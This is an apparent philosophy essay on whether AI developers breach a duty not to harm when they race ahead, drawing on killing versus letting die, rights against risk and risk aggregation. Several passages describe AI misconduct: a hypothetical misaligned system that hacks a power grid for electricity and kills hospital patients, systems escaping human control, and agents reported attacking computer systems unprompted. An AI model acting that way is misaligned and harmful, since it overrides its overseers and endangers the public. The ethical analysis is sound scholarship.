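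The case is different for a man of fifty who dies of a lung disease because the company has slowed the work that might have cured him. He loses years he could have had only through the company's efforts. Securing them against its wishes would mean forcing its staff to keep working and its investors to keep paying, although the company has taken nothing from him. Both properties are present, so on Kamm's account the company lets him die. His death may be just as bad as the teacher's, and he may suffer more, but his claim against the company is weaker than hers.

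The comparison fits a company that restrains itself much better than a government that bans the work. Under a ban, the patient loses years that the developers, not the government, would have helped him gain. Stopping the developers also does not spare the government any burden of helping him.

Alastair Norcross, a consequentialist, thinks that Kamm's properties do not separate killing from letting die as neatly as she supposes. In *Off Her Trolley?* (2008), he observes that every victim of a killing needed the killer's "help" to stay alive, since he needed the killer not to kill him. A killer who has to refrain is also interfered with, in a sense. Kamm replied in *Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics* (2008) that someone can "help" by refraining from a threat only if he is the one who would present it, and that the threat is to something the victim already had without him. This is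 a good answer, because the teacher does not owe her life to every company that refrains from endangering it. But Norcross also suspects that we can't distinguish helping from merely not killing unless we already rely on the distinction between doing and allowing. If so, the two properties can't give us an independent reason to think that distinction important.

Kamm accepts that some killings have one or both properties, and that these can be as easy to justify as letting die. Suppose a woman's blood is keeping a stranger alive through a tube, and she can free herself only by doing something that kills him. If she does it, he loses only life that he was getting from her. Norcross replies that in that case the properties matter, rather than the difference between killing and letting die. He compares Kamm's reasoning with the claim that a pint of Guinness is better for you than a glass of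 it because a glass may or may not be a pint, when the difference comes from how much you drink. He may be right, but the priority argument doesn't depend on the word "killing". It requires that the teacher have a stronger complaint than the patient, and if the two properties matter, her complaint is stronger whatever we call her death.

### Rachels's bathtub cases

In 1975 James Rachels published the most famous argument against the doctrine. In his example, Smith will inherit a fortune if his six-year-old cousin dies, so he drowns the boy in the bath. Jones has the same motive and plan, but as he enters the bathroom, his cousin slips, hits his head and falls face down in the water. Jones watches him drown, ready to push his head under if necessary. Rachels thought that Jones behaved just as badly as Smith, and concluded that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. He argued that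 when a killing is worse, something else must explain why.

Kamm doubts that the two men are morally equal. She asks what we could do to each of them if it would bring the child back to life, and thinks we could kill Smith but not Jones. If that is right, Smith has made himself liable to something that Jones has not, and our disgust at both men hides the difference. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* quotes a similar point from Richard Trammell, that two wines mixed with green persimmon juice are still different wines even though you can't tell them apart. Not everyone will share Kamm's verdict. Norcross complains that he has found nobody who agrees with her about many of her cases.

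Scott Hill, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, points out that Smith and Jones had different options. Jones could have killed his cousin or let him die, but Smith's cousin was in no danger, so Smith could not merely have let him die. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin already drowning and decides to kill him anyway. Hill thinks this man behaves worse than either Smith or Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die.

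Kagan also rejects the doctrine, but he criticizes Rachels's method of arguing against it. Rachels assumes that a factor that matters morally will make a difference in every pair of cases that are otherwise alike. But other pairs give the opposite result. Most people think the mountain rescue worker in Woollard's survey may drive past Charlie but may not push the boulder onto him. If Rachels's pair could show that the distinction never matters, this pair could show that it does, and we would have proved a contradiction.

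Kagan traces the mistake to what he calls the additive assumption, that an act's moral status is the sum of the separate contributions of its good and bad features. On that assumption, killing would add the same amount of wrong wherever it occurred. But Kagan asks why the features should be added rather than multiplied or combined in some other way. A feature that usually matters may lose its importance when others are present.

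Norcross thinks this is too easy on defenders of the doctrine. Both of Rachels's cases take place in bathrooms, but nobody thinks his conclusion holds only in bathrooms. Anyone who says the distinction matters in some cases but not others should explain why.

Quinn explains that the doctrine concerns what could justify an act, not how much to blame someone who had no justification. In his example, a householder has a right that the police not enter his home without permission, and a stronger right that ordinary citizens not do so. It therefore takes less to justify entry by the police. But an unjustified police break-in is at least as bad as a neighbour's, because blame depends more on motive and expected harm than on the strength of the right.

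Neither Smith nor Jones has any justification, so their case cannot show whether killing needs more justification than letting die. The difference appears once they have a serious reason to act as they do. If saving the boy would have cost Jones his own life, it would have been permissible for him to let the boy drown, but Smith would not have been permitted to drown the boy to save himself. Rachels's argument therefore does not refute premise 1, though it gives reason to doubt that delay is always innocent. A company that held back a cure to raise the price of its older drugs could be as much to blame as one that endangered people to make money.

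### The disease experiment and the charge of framing

Another objection, from psychology, is that people's judgements about cases may be poor evidence for anything if small changes of wording can reverse them. *Doing, Allowing, Framing* (Colombo 2024) describes the best-known experiment, by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the sure option.

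The second group read that 400 people would die under the sure option, and that the gamble had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Both groups were offered the same two programmes, in which the sure option leaves 200 people alive and the gamble leaves 200 alive on average. But only 22% of the second group chose the sure option.

Kahneman and Tversky argue that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, which the wording sets. "Saved" suggests a starting point in which all 600 die, so 200 survivors are a gain, and people prefer a certain gain to a gamble. "Die" suggests one in which all 600 live, so 400 deaths are a loss, and people will gamble to avoid a certain loss.

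Horowitz (1998), in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory*, connected this result with the doctrine of doing and allowing. On her account, people who read that 400 will die see the sure programme as doing harm, while people who read that 200 will live see it as doing good and merely allowing the other deaths. If she is right, the doctrine may reflect only our dislike of losses, and what counts as a loss may depend on how the outcome is described. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong concluded from experiments like these that our moral intuitions about harming are deeply unreliable.

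This could distort arguments about AI. One writer can say that a year's delay will kill millions of patients, and another that it will fail to save them. The first treats the patients as already cured and the second as already dying, so readers may react differently even though both writers agree about how many people will be alive at the end of the year.

In *Moral intuitions, cognitive psychology, and the harming-versus-not-aiding distinction*, Kamm (1998) replied that the difference between harming and not aiding is not the same as the difference between a loss and a missed gain. For example, if a snake bites a healthy walker and a passer-by withholds the antivenom in her bag, the walker loses the life he had a minute ago, so his death is a loss and not just a missed gain. Yet the passer-by has only failed to aid him, and we don't judge her as we would judge someone who had poisoned him.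 If our judgements depended only on losses, we would judge the two alike.

Horowitz could answer that once the snake has bitten the walker, we start to think of him as a dying man, so the antivenom would be a gain. But if the starting point can move whenever a case seems to contradict her theory, the theory is compatible with almost any judgement we make. The disease experiment also doesn't directly test judgements about killing. A health official who picks the sure programme does not kill 400 people, however we describe the choice. The experiment shows that wording affects how people feel about risk, but it would take further argument to show that the same effect explains their objections to killing.

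Experiments on killing itself give mixed results. Lewis Petrinovich and Patricia O'Neill asked people about a runaway trolley that will hit five people unless a bystander diverts it towards one person. Respondents agreed more strongly with diverting it when the question was worded in terms of saving people rather than killing them, but Colombo notes that they judged it permissible under either wording. Norcross has given hundreds of students the trolley case and a case in which a surgeon could kill a healthy man and use his organs to save five people. When the trolley case came first, more than 95% approved of diverting the trolley and about 85% condemned taking the organs. When the organ case came first, even more condemned taking the organs, and far fewer approved of diverting the trolley. Putting the organ case first therefore mostly made students less willing to permit killing, and most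 objected to killing the healthy man in either order.

Norcross's other classroom experiment, borrowed from the philosopher Peter Unger, is stronger evidence against the doctrine. A trolley will kill six people unless someone sends a large man on motorised roller skates into its path, which will kill him. When students heard only these two options, usually between 65% and 75% said that it was wrong to kill the man. When Norcross added two more ways of stopping the trolley, one that would kill three people and one that would kill two, between 75% and 85% said that killing the one man was permissible. Yet all the students agreed that the extra options should make no moral difference. Bartels (2008) found something similar in a study of policies that harmed a resource to prevent greater harm to it. When people judged such a policy on its own, their approval depended partly on how far they endorsed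 moral rules. When they compared it with letting the greater harm happen, the total harm affected their approval, but the distinction between doing and allowing did not.

Results like these are a reason to trust arguments such as Quinn's and Woollard's more than popular opinion about trolley cases, though these arguments also start from judgements about cases. Colombo proposes a compromise that treats the distinction between doing and allowing harm as a rule of thumb. We tend to say that someone does harm when her behaviour departs from the normal course of events and explains the harm by itself. In everyday life, such behaviour usually also involves other things that matter, such as an intention to hurt someone or a breach of an accepted rule. The rule of thumb is least reliable in unfamiliar cases, or where people disagree about what is normal. AI is such a case, because someone who regards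 rapid progress as normal will see a slowdown as an intervention that leads to deaths, while someone who regards the world without superintelligence as normal will see the race to build it as the intervention.

### What consequentialists conclude

Consequentialists think we should stop treating the distinction between doing and allowing harm as important in its own right, but they can still explain why most people treat it that way. Bennett suggested that it is usually easy to avoid doing harm but often difficult to prevent it. Being responsible for a death is worse when one could easily have avoided it, so killing normally looks worse than letting die. When a killing and a letting die are equally hard to avoid, and alike in other ways, Bennett saw no moral difference between them.

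Bennett also rejected a common excuse for allowing harm. A company that withholds a cure might say that the patients would have died anyway if the company had never existed. Bennett replies that a company that never existed would have made no choice, whereas this one could have saved them and chose not to. He is surely right that the company needs a better defence. Woollard supplies part of one in reply to Bennett, arguing that a duty to make a particular thing happen restricts a person's freedom far more than a duty to avoid a few particular acts. For example, a duty to cure a disease could take up a chemist's whole life, while the duty not to poison anyone leaves her free to do almost anything with it.

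Ordinary morality would change greatly without the distinction between doing and allowing harm. Either killing would be much easier to justify than we think, or letting people die would be much harder. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that there would be no objection to bombing innocent civilians where this minimized deaths in a war, but there should be an outcry about our failure to save millions of children from malnutrition and measles.

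Some consequentialists say that failing to give $1,000 to save a stranger is as bad as killing one, and admit that they don't give the money because they are weak. Kamm doubts that consequentialists believe this, since nobody who had killed a person in the street for $1,000 would blame weakness and carry on as before. The objection is fair against particular people, but it doesn't show that their view is wrong, because they may believe something true and not be moved by it.

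A consequentialist may well favour delaying AI, for instance because he thinks a catastrophe is likely or that it would also destroy the lives of future generations. But if he came to think that racing would lead to slightly fewer deaths overall, he would not object to it merely because it also meant killing people who would otherwise have lived.

Kamm offers a case in which this indifference is hard to accept. A trolley is heading towards five people, and a bystander could divert it onto a track where it would kill five others. If killing were no harder to justify than letting die, it should not matter which she did. Yet it seems clear that she must leave the trolley alone. The example gives premise 1 some support that does not depend on anyone's motives, because the bystander bears no ill will towards either group. However, she would also have to leave the trolley alone if the duty not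 to kill only broke ties, and the priority argument needs that duty to outweigh at least some difference in numbers.

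## Whether imposing a risk of death breaches the duty not to harm

Nearly all the cases behind the doctrine of doing and allowing involve certain death. The man in the road will die if the rescuers drive over him, and the bystander at the switch knows whom the trolley will hit. A reviewer for Jotwell, a website where law professors recommend new scholarship, notes that philosophers have paid relatively little attention to risky conduct, partly because their examples usually fix the outcome in advance. AI developers do not know whether their systems will kill anyone, but according to premise 2 of the priority argument, they still breach a negative duty, because the same duty that forbids killing people also forbids exposing them to a risk of death.

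In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines that you are in a taxi with your two closest relatives. The bridge ahead has begun to lift for a ship, and the driver asks whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström assumes that any sane passenger would say no. He compares the driver with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release GPT-5.

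Häggström admits the comparison is imperfect. Nobody has a reliable figure for the danger of a new AI model, and the stakes are far higher than in the taxi. The driver also asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked almost none of the people he might endanger. Häggström thinks all these differences make Altman's duty of restraint stronger than the driver's. But the benefits are also larger, since a cure for cancer is worth far more than saving five minutes. If one of the passengers were having a heart attack and the only hospital were across the canal, some people would tell the driver to jump.

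Now suppose the driver doesn't ask his sleeping passengers. He jumps the gap, the car lands safely and they never find out. OpenAI released GPT-5 soon after Häggström's essay, and no catastrophe followed. If there had been a real chance of one, would the company have wronged the people it endangered? David McCarthy and John Oberdiek believe that people have a right not to be put at risk, which the company would have infringed. Judith Jarvis Thomson's work suggests that people have a right only not to be harmed, which a company that harms nobody doesn't infringe. Sven Ove Hansson thinks the answer depends on whether the risk was part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the people who bear it.

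### A right against risk itself

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, argues that each of us has a right that others not impose risks of harm on us. The best support comes from cases in which no harm results. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, describes a man who puts one bullet in a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a sleeping person and pulls the trigger. The chamber is empty and the victim sleeps on. Still, a passer-by could have used force to stop the man, and the state could punish him. As Smith observes, these are the usual signs that someone has infringed a right.

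Stefánsson's *How a pure risk of harm can itself be a harm* defines a pure risk as one that never leads to the harm in question and that its potential victims don't know about. The risk from AI isn't pure in this sense, even if no catastrophe ever occurs, because many people know about it and some are frightened.

On McCarthy's view, a developer whose system had a real chance of killing everyone has infringed everyone's right not to be put at risk, even if the system never harms anybody. Whether the developer acted permissibly depends on the risk and the likely benefits at the time, not on how things turned out.

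If such a right were absolute, it would forbid the everyday risks that Decker mentions, such as driving to work. It would even forbid making toast, because the toaster might start a fire that kills a neighbour. Holm (2016), in *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, considers two ways to avoid this. We could say that only risks above a certain level infringe the right, or that people may sometimes infringe it as long as they compensate the person put at risk.

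McCarthy chooses to make the right less than absolute. Suppose you are away on holiday and I suddenly need a little of a drug that you own in order to stay alive. I may take it, although it is yours and you have a right that I not take it. I owe you compensation afterwards, which would be hard to explain if you had no right in the first place. (A developer whose system killed everyone would have nobody left to compensate.)

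McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the harm by its probability, so a 1% chance of a 100-unit harm is as great a burden as a certain one-unit harm. The greater the burden, the more good an act must do to be permissible. Ordinary driving burdens each passer-by so little that the pleasure of a Sunday outing can justify it. Speeding needs a better reason, such as getting a critically injured person to hospital. McCarthy thinks that, in normal circumstances, no amount of good could justify exposing someone to high levels of radiation without her consent.

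If McCarthy is right, premise 2 is true, but that alone doesn't show that developers should stop. Even a very safe release would infringe the rights of eight billion people, though it could be permissible if it did enough good. The right matters because the good has to outweigh the burden, probably by a wide margin. The right also helps explain why a government could stop a developer before anything had gone wrong. McCarthy holds that people may use proportionate force to prevent someone from impermissibly infringing a right, and that governments may punish impermissible infringements.

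Smith objects that this makes rights too easy to override. If making toast infringes the neighbour's right, then preferring toast to bread is enough to justify infringing a right. McCarthy suspects that trivial infringements seem odd only because we are still attracted to the idea that rights are absolute. He also thinks we don't take risks seriously enough, including very small risks to a great many people at once.

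McCarthy argues for the right by showing that it explains our judgements about what people may do, but this doesn't explain why a risk that causes no harm should matter to the person who bore it. Oberdiek answers that risk reduces people's autonomy by taking away safe options, much as a trap makes a path unsafe whether or not anyone steps in it. This is a little strained for the sleeping man, who had no plans to go anywhere. It fits AI better, because a system that could kill everyone would leave people with no safe options for as long as the danger lasted.

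Some philosophers go further and count the risk as a harm in itself. Rowe (2021) points out in *Can a risk of harm itself be a harm* that in tort law people can claim compensation only for a foreseeable loss or harm. If a risk were itself a harm, many more acts would call for compensation.

Oberdiek holds that risk depends on the available evidence. On his view, the man with the revolver put his victim at risk even if the bullet was in another chamber all along, because the man had no evidence about where it was. Similarly, an AI system that was safe from the start could still have imposed a risk if the evidence at the time left its safety in doubt. The dispute about AI is then about what the evidence shows, since builders who think the danger is negligible will deny that they are imposing any serious risk. Häggström thinks the burden is on them to demonstrate convincingly that the risk is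 small before they release a system, and that they have so far failed to do so.

### A right only not to be harmed

In "Imposing Risks", Thomson imagines that she turns on her stove and accidentally causes her neighbour's death. She holds that she was permitted to turn on the stove but ought not to have caused the death. This suggests a simpler account, on which the neighbour has a right not to be killed but no further right against risk. On this account, a risk matters because the person imposing it may end up infringing that right. If nobody is harmed, they have infringed no one's right.

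On this account, a developer whose system never does harm is like the taxi driver who lands safely. We could call the driver reckless and take away his licence, but his passengers could not complain that he had harmed them. That may be acceptable for a taxi, but it is awkward for AI, because people can't know in advance whether they will have a complaint, and if the worst happens, nobody will be left to make one.

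The right not to be harmed can still guide a developer who doesn't know what will happen. In *The paralysis argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) borrow a method from the philosopher Seth Lazar. We rank the possible outcomes by the strength of our moral reasons for or against them, so that killing someone ranks below letting someone die, and then weight each outcome by its probability. If, for illustration, killing one person is as hard to justify as letting ten die, then a one-in-ten chance of killing someone counts as heavily as the certainty of letting one person die.

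The duty not to kill therefore keeps its extra weight when death is uncertain, but the reason against acting weakens as death becomes less likely. Someone who reasons this way will largely agree with McCarthy about most risks before the outcome is known, and will disagree with him mainly about whether taking a risk wrongs anyone if no harm results. The priority argument requires only that a chance of killing people count against racing for the same reason, and with the same extra weight, as killing them would, so it does not depend on a right against risk.

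The size of the risk may also matter after someone has died. Lazar (2017) argues in *Risky Killing* that killing an innocent person is worse if the act was riskier, because a riskier act shows less respect for the victim and undermines his security more. On this view, if an AI system killed people, its developer would have wronged them more seriously by running a 10% risk than by running a one-in-a-million risk, even though they would have died in either case.

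### Risk within a fair system

Hansson also starts from a right not to be put at risk, but he doesn't think we can decide when to override it just by comparing total benefits with total risks. In his view, people may expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

Roads are a good example. Every passing car puts a cyclist in some danger, but she also relies on ambulances and deliveries, and she may drive herself if she wants to. Everyone must obey the same speed limits. The arrangement isn't perfectly fair, but a driver who follows the rules can give the cyclist a better justification for the risk than the claim that his journey does more good than harm overall.

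On Hansson's view, a developer may wrong some people and not others by exposing them all to a risk, even if its system never does any harm. Suppose an AI company's system endangers everyone, but the company offers its new medicines only in rich countries. The company wrongs people in poor countries because they bear the risk and get nothing for it. The same risk might be acceptable if every country shared in the cures and every developer had to follow the same safety rules.

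An AI race doesn't look like a fair system, since companies largely set their own limits and each is under pressure not to slow down alone. But Hansson's condition can be met without eliminating the risk or letting everybody run an AI company, just as the cyclist doesn't have to own a car. It is still demanding, because the system has to benefit each person who bears the risk. The hope of better medicine in old age might not make up for a large chance that a healthy child will die before she grows up.

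### Why a limit on each act fails

Smith shows how someone could evade a limit under which the right against risk applies only above some level, such as a one-in-500,000 chance of death. Many people would say that smaller risks wrong nobody. In Smith's example, a man has 100,000 revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in it. He takes one at random, spins the cylinder and fires at someone who is asleep. If each revolver has six chambers, the chance of death is one in 600,000, which is within the limit. Yet the extra revolvers don't entitle him to play Russian roulette on other people, however much he enjoys it.

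McCarthy thinks that intentions explain the difference between these cases, because someone who plays Russian roulette on another person intends to impose a risk, whereas someone who makes toast merely foresees it. Smith replies with the case of a man with a broken toaster who agrees to play the game with the 100,000 revolvers because a third party offers him a slice of toast for doing so. He wants only the toast, but he behaves hardly any better than a man who enjoys the risk.

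Smith looks instead at what we would need to explain if someone died. If a man's toaster led to his neighbour's death, we would ask how that could have happened. Perhaps the wiring was faulty and the man had fallen asleep. If the revolver killed the neighbour, we would need no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and this one was as likely as any other. Smith suggests that we have a right that others not act in ways that have our death as a normal outcome, even a very improbable one.

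This is partly why it matters whether Amodei is right to reject the view of AI as a roll of cosmic dice. If an AI system could take over only after several independent safeguards had failed, a takeover would be like the fire, and we would ask what had gone wrong. But if developers cannot tell what their systems will try to do, and luck determines whether a new one is dangerous, a takeover would be more like the gunshot. The swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked computer systems without being asked suggests that developers still depend partly on luck.

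Smith doesn't intend normality to replace probability. He accepts that doubling the number of revolvers halves the risk in one ordinary sense, and that this may make the game less bad. So even if an AI catastrophe would be a normal outcome of racing, we would still want to know how likely it is.

### How small risks add up

A limit on the risk of each act also fails when people act more than once, as Frank Jackson and Michael Smith showed with an example about skiers. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop each one only by shooting him. You may shoot a skier who means to kill, but not an innocent one, and you can't be sure whether either skier is innocent. Suppose a rule allows you to shoot someone if the chance that he is innocent is below 5%, and the chance for each skier is 4%. The rule allows you to shoot either one. But if the chances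 are independent, there is a 7.8% chance that at least one is innocent, so the rule seems to forbid shooting both.

Häggström sees the same difficulty in a proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson suggested that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction that we would accept from continued AI development. He set his own at 2%, reasoning that AI might save us from other dangers that threaten to wipe us out. Häggström won't name his own figure, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts well into double digits. He warns against applying a limit like Aaronson's to each release. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for every new model from OpenAI's rivals.

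If each release carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving 35 releases is 0.98³⁵, or 49.3%. So 35 releases carry a 50.7% chance of catastrophe, even though each one is within the limit. To keep the total risk from all 35 at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.058%, or roughly one in 1,700.

This calculation assumes that each release is as dangerous as the last. A series of safe releases might show that the danger was smaller than people had feared. But new models are usually more capable than old ones, so the next could be the first able to do great harm.

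Small risks can add up without making a practice wrong. MacAskill and Mogensen cite figures showing that the average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and that about three in every 1,000 accidents are fatal. A lifetime of driving therefore carries roughly a 1% chance of being in a fatal accident, similar to the risk in the canal jump. Most people still think they may drive, because they compare the lifetime risk of driving with its lifetime benefits, not with the benefit of saving five minutes.

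It therefore makes more sense to limit the total risk from a course of conduct than the risk from each act. Aaronson did this, since his 2% covers all continued AI development. But then somebody has to divide the 2% among the releases, and no company can tell how much is left without knowing what its rivals will do.

### One chance in a million for eight billion people

A fixed limit on probability also fails to account for how many people might die. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine that you are about to press a button that will bring you some modest benefit but might kill one person. The probability is just low enough that you are supposed to disregard it. You then learn that the button has the same probability of killing a million people. They think you clearly must reconsider, and they are surely right.

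McCarthy makes a related point with the case of a man who wants to get rid of a toxic chemical cheaply. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbour will have a one-in-100,000 chance of dying. If he pours it into a river, a million people will each have a one-in-a-million chance. If only the risk from the pond is high enough to infringe a right, he wrongs his neighbour by using the pond but wrongs nobody by using the river, although the river would cause 100,000 times as many deaths on average. McCarthy suggests that the rights of the million people combine into a stronger objection than the neighbour's, but admits that it is unclear how rights combine.

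Häggström does a similar calculation for AI. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected death toll is 8,000. Yet each person faces no more danger than Jones, a man in one of McCarthy's examples who lives beside a country road and has a one-in-a-million chance of being killed by a Sunday driver. Jones can't reasonably demand that the driver stay at home. Releasing the model therefore looks as innocent as the Sunday drive if we consider each person's complaint separately, but as bad as an act expected to kill 8,000 people if we add the complaints together.

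The model and the river differ in an important way that the average doesn't show. If the people along the river face independent risks, the chance that at least one of them will die is about 63%. If AI kills either everyone or no one, the model has a 99.9999% chance of killing no one. Someone who wanted above all to avoid causing any death would therefore prefer releasing the model to polluting the river. That would be a strange reason to prefer it, since the only other possible outcome is that everyone dies.

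The same feature means that a developer can't make the risk to each person small by spreading it over more people. The man at the river may be likely to kill somebody while putting each person in very little danger. But if an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying in it is the same as the chance that it happens. At Aaronson's 2%, each person's risk of being killed would be 20,000 times the risk to Jones. Anyone who thinks we have a right only against high risks should agree that such a developer infringes that right.

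Häggström thinks that his figure of 8,000 deaths deserves very serious weight, but he isn't prepared to condemn the release on that basis alone, because multiplying a very small probability by an enormous loss can lead to strange results. In Pascal's wager, for example, even a slight chance of an infinite reward seems to outweigh everything else. Häggström also shows that the same one-in-a-million chance means 10 billion deaths if we include the 10 million billion people who Bostrom thinks could live on Earth in future. He now considers this an impractical detour, since people alive today are already in danger.

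His doubts concern very small probabilities, so they don't help a developer who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 2% or 10%. We routinely take risks of that size into account when we choose medical treatments or buy insurance, and nobody considers those decisions Pascalian.

### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen argue that the doctrine of doing and allowing has absurd results once we take all the uncertain effects of our actions into account. Suppose you drive to the supermarket and slightly delay other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds can change which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child may be born. That child will then affect other people's journeys and conceptions. After several generations, the world may contain many people who would never have existed if you had stayed at home. Some of them will cause fatal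 accidents, and others will save lives.

This matters if the duty not to harm is stronger than the duty to aid, because the lives saved then don't cancel out the deaths. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the drive to the supermarket with shaking a sealed box containing a pair of enchanted dice. You get a dollar for shaking it. A low roll saves a life and a high roll kills someone.

A defender of the doctrine should leave the box alone, and for the same reason she should not drive. If she stays home, people will still live and die, but she will only have allowed it. Since nearly everything she could do has effects of this kind, she should do as little as possible. MacAskill and Mogensen don't recommend such inaction, and they think the most promising way for her to avoid it is to accept a very demanding duty to improve the long-term future.

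She might object that the causal chain from her driving to a crash in the distant future is too long and obscure for her to count as doing harm. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with the example of an illusionist who presents a machine with millions of mechanisms. Nobody knows how it works, only that if you press its button, the person in the middle of the front row will die. If you press it, you kill that person. Likewise, an AI developer can't avoid responsibility just by pointing out that nobody understands what happens inside its models.

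Unruh (2023) gives a more promising reply in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences*. She argues that doing harm is no harder to justify than allowing it when the action raises nobody's risk of harm beforehand. For example, your trip to the supermarket could affect whether someone who might be alive a century from now dies in a crash. But as far as anyone can tell when you set out, the trip is as likely to save any given person as to kill her. It doesn't raise her risk, so even if it does lead to her death, the constraint against doing harm gives you no special reason to have stayed at home.

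Unruh's proposal may also explain why shaking the box seems worse than driving to the supermarket. We may be picturing a particular person whom a high roll would kill, and shaking the box raises his chance of dying. If the person who might die and the person who might live were picked at random from the same crowd, shaking the box would hardly change anyone's chances, and it would be less obvious that you should refuse to shake it.

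People can foresee the danger from racing to develop AI, unlike these distant effects. Developers discuss how their systems might get out of control, and many think that going faster makes this more likely. A healthy child might otherwise expect to live another 80 years. If racing raises her chance of dying in a catastrophe by more than it lowers her chance of dying from disease, it raises her overall risk of death. On Unruh's view, the doctrine then applies to racing even if many sick people's chances improve, because it is enough that somebody's risk goes up.

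A developer could reply that racing makes everyone safer, including the child. Aaronson's hope that AI will save us from other dangers could support this. But the developer would have to show that racing makes the child safer than developing AI more slowly would, not just safer than never developing it. Even that might not be enough, since Kagan's king harmed his queen while leaving her better off overall.

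Unruh's reply does not fully absolve the driver, because the trip to the supermarket also foreseeably puts pedestrians along the road at risk. If we still think the driver may go, it is because the danger to each pedestrian is tiny and the roads are useful to pedestrians too. A developer that believes its work has a 2% chance of killing everyone cannot call the danger tiny, so it has to argue that the potential benefits are great enough to justify the risk.

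## Who imposes the risk when many race and a machine does the harm

Premise 2 of the priority argument is that racing imposes a risk of death on other people, which leaves open who imposes the risk. If an AI system ever kills people, its developer may blame the system or argue that a rival would have built it anyway. The government may say that it didn't build the system. So premise 2 could be true of only some parties to the race.

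### When the system chooses the harmful act

Suppose a company trains an AI system to manage its computers, but the system pursues a goal nobody gave it. Researchers call such a system misaligned. The system breaks into a power company's network to get more electricity, and hospital patients die in the resulting blackout. Did the AI company's staff kill the patients, or did they only make it possible for the system to kill them?

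On Foot's account, someone does harm by initiating the sequence of events that leads to it. The patients were in no danger from the system until the company trained it and switched it on, so the company seems to have initiated the sequence. Similarly, a man who lets a hungry tiger loose in a village doesn't merely allow it to kill people, even though the tiger picks its own victims and he may hope it won't kill anyone.

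On Quinn's account, the company can't claim that it only failed to give the system the right goals or to shut it down in time. The system it was running caused the deaths, so running it explains them much more directly than the rescue worker's driving explained Charlie's death. Her driving explained his death only by explaining why she didn't free him.

Still, both accounts were designed for human agents, and in *The New Trolley Problem*, an article on driverless cars, Woollard warns against simply transferring them to machines. Rights against harm protect people mainly from one another. Lightning doesn't infringe anyone's rights, and a driverless car isn't quite like lightning or a human driver. The philosophers Talbot, Jenkins and Purves, whom Woollard discusses, place such machines nearer to natural disasters because they think machines without consciousness can't act for reasons. Yet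 they find it hard to see how designing and deploying a machine that will kill a particular person is less wrong than killing that person oneself. But the designer in their example programs the machine to violate the victim's rights, and Woollard notes that they may not think the same about someone who merely fails to program a machine to respect rights. Most AI developers who fear a catastrophe are in that second position.

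Woollard gives two examples to show that intention doesn't settle whether someone does harm or merely allows it. In one, a log is rolling towards my enemy and I could stop it with a stone, but I don't because I want it to hurt him. I merely allow the harm, even though I intend it. In the other, my car skids towards a pedestrian and I am too frightened to swerve. I don't want anyone hurt, but I still do harm, because people treat a car as an extension of its driver's body. So a developer isn't exempt from premise 2 just because it never wanted the system to kill.

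No one's relation to an autonomous machine is exactly like a driver's relation to a car. Woollard thinks our present concepts may not settle who counts as doing what such a machine does, and that we may have to agree on conventions. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #86* that AI companies face lawsuits over losses of control, so courts may soon have to set some of these conventions.

Not every convention would be acceptable. Woollard imagines a driverless car taking a passenger to hospital down a narrow road where a pedestrian is trapped. If the car stops, the passenger will die. Woollard thinks it must still stop, and finds any ethics of driverless cars that let it crush the pedestrian utterly implausible. This is surely right, so handing the driving to a machine doesn't make it permissible to run over one person while taking another to be cured.

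Kamm's view of machines supports the same conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argued in 2020 that a machine can violate a victim's moral status just as a human agent can. If killing is wrong because of the victim's moral status, it should matter little to the patients in the blackout whether a person or a program cut off the power. Some philosophers defend the duty not to kill by appealing to the agent's point of view, and their reasons may not apply to a machine without experiences.

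The company might do better to argue that its system is itself a moral agent. Christian List thinks AI systems could become morally responsible in roughly the way corporations are. If he is right, the company may not have killed anyone, just as a mother has not killed anyone when her grown son commits murder. But the company bears more responsibility than the mother, because it selected its system's goals, ran thousands of copies of it and put it to work for paying customers.

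Other philosophers worry about a "responsibility gap", in which no one is responsible for a harm because the machine isn't the kind of thing that can be responsible and its makers had no control over it. Sven Nyholm's solution is to build only machines that people can adjust and switch off, so that the people remain responsible as supervisors. A system that escaped human control would no longer fit his model. But losing control would hardly excuse a company that knew it might happen, just as having no brakes doesn't excuse a driver who disconnected them himself.

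### When a person misuses the system

Unlike a misaligned system, a terrorist who uses a publicly available model to help him make a deadly virus understands what he is doing and could choose not to do it. Most people would say that he kills his victims and that the company supplied part of the means. A company whose misaligned system kills people has nobody comparable to blame, just as the owner of a tiger that kills someone has nobody comparable to blame.

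The company may still have breached a negative duty. Suppose a chemist sells arsenic to a customer who says he wants it to poison his wife. The chemist helps to kill her, even though her husband gives her the poison, and he could have met his duty by keeping the shop shut. Releasing a model that helps terrorists also raises other people's chance of being killed, so it imposes a risk on them.

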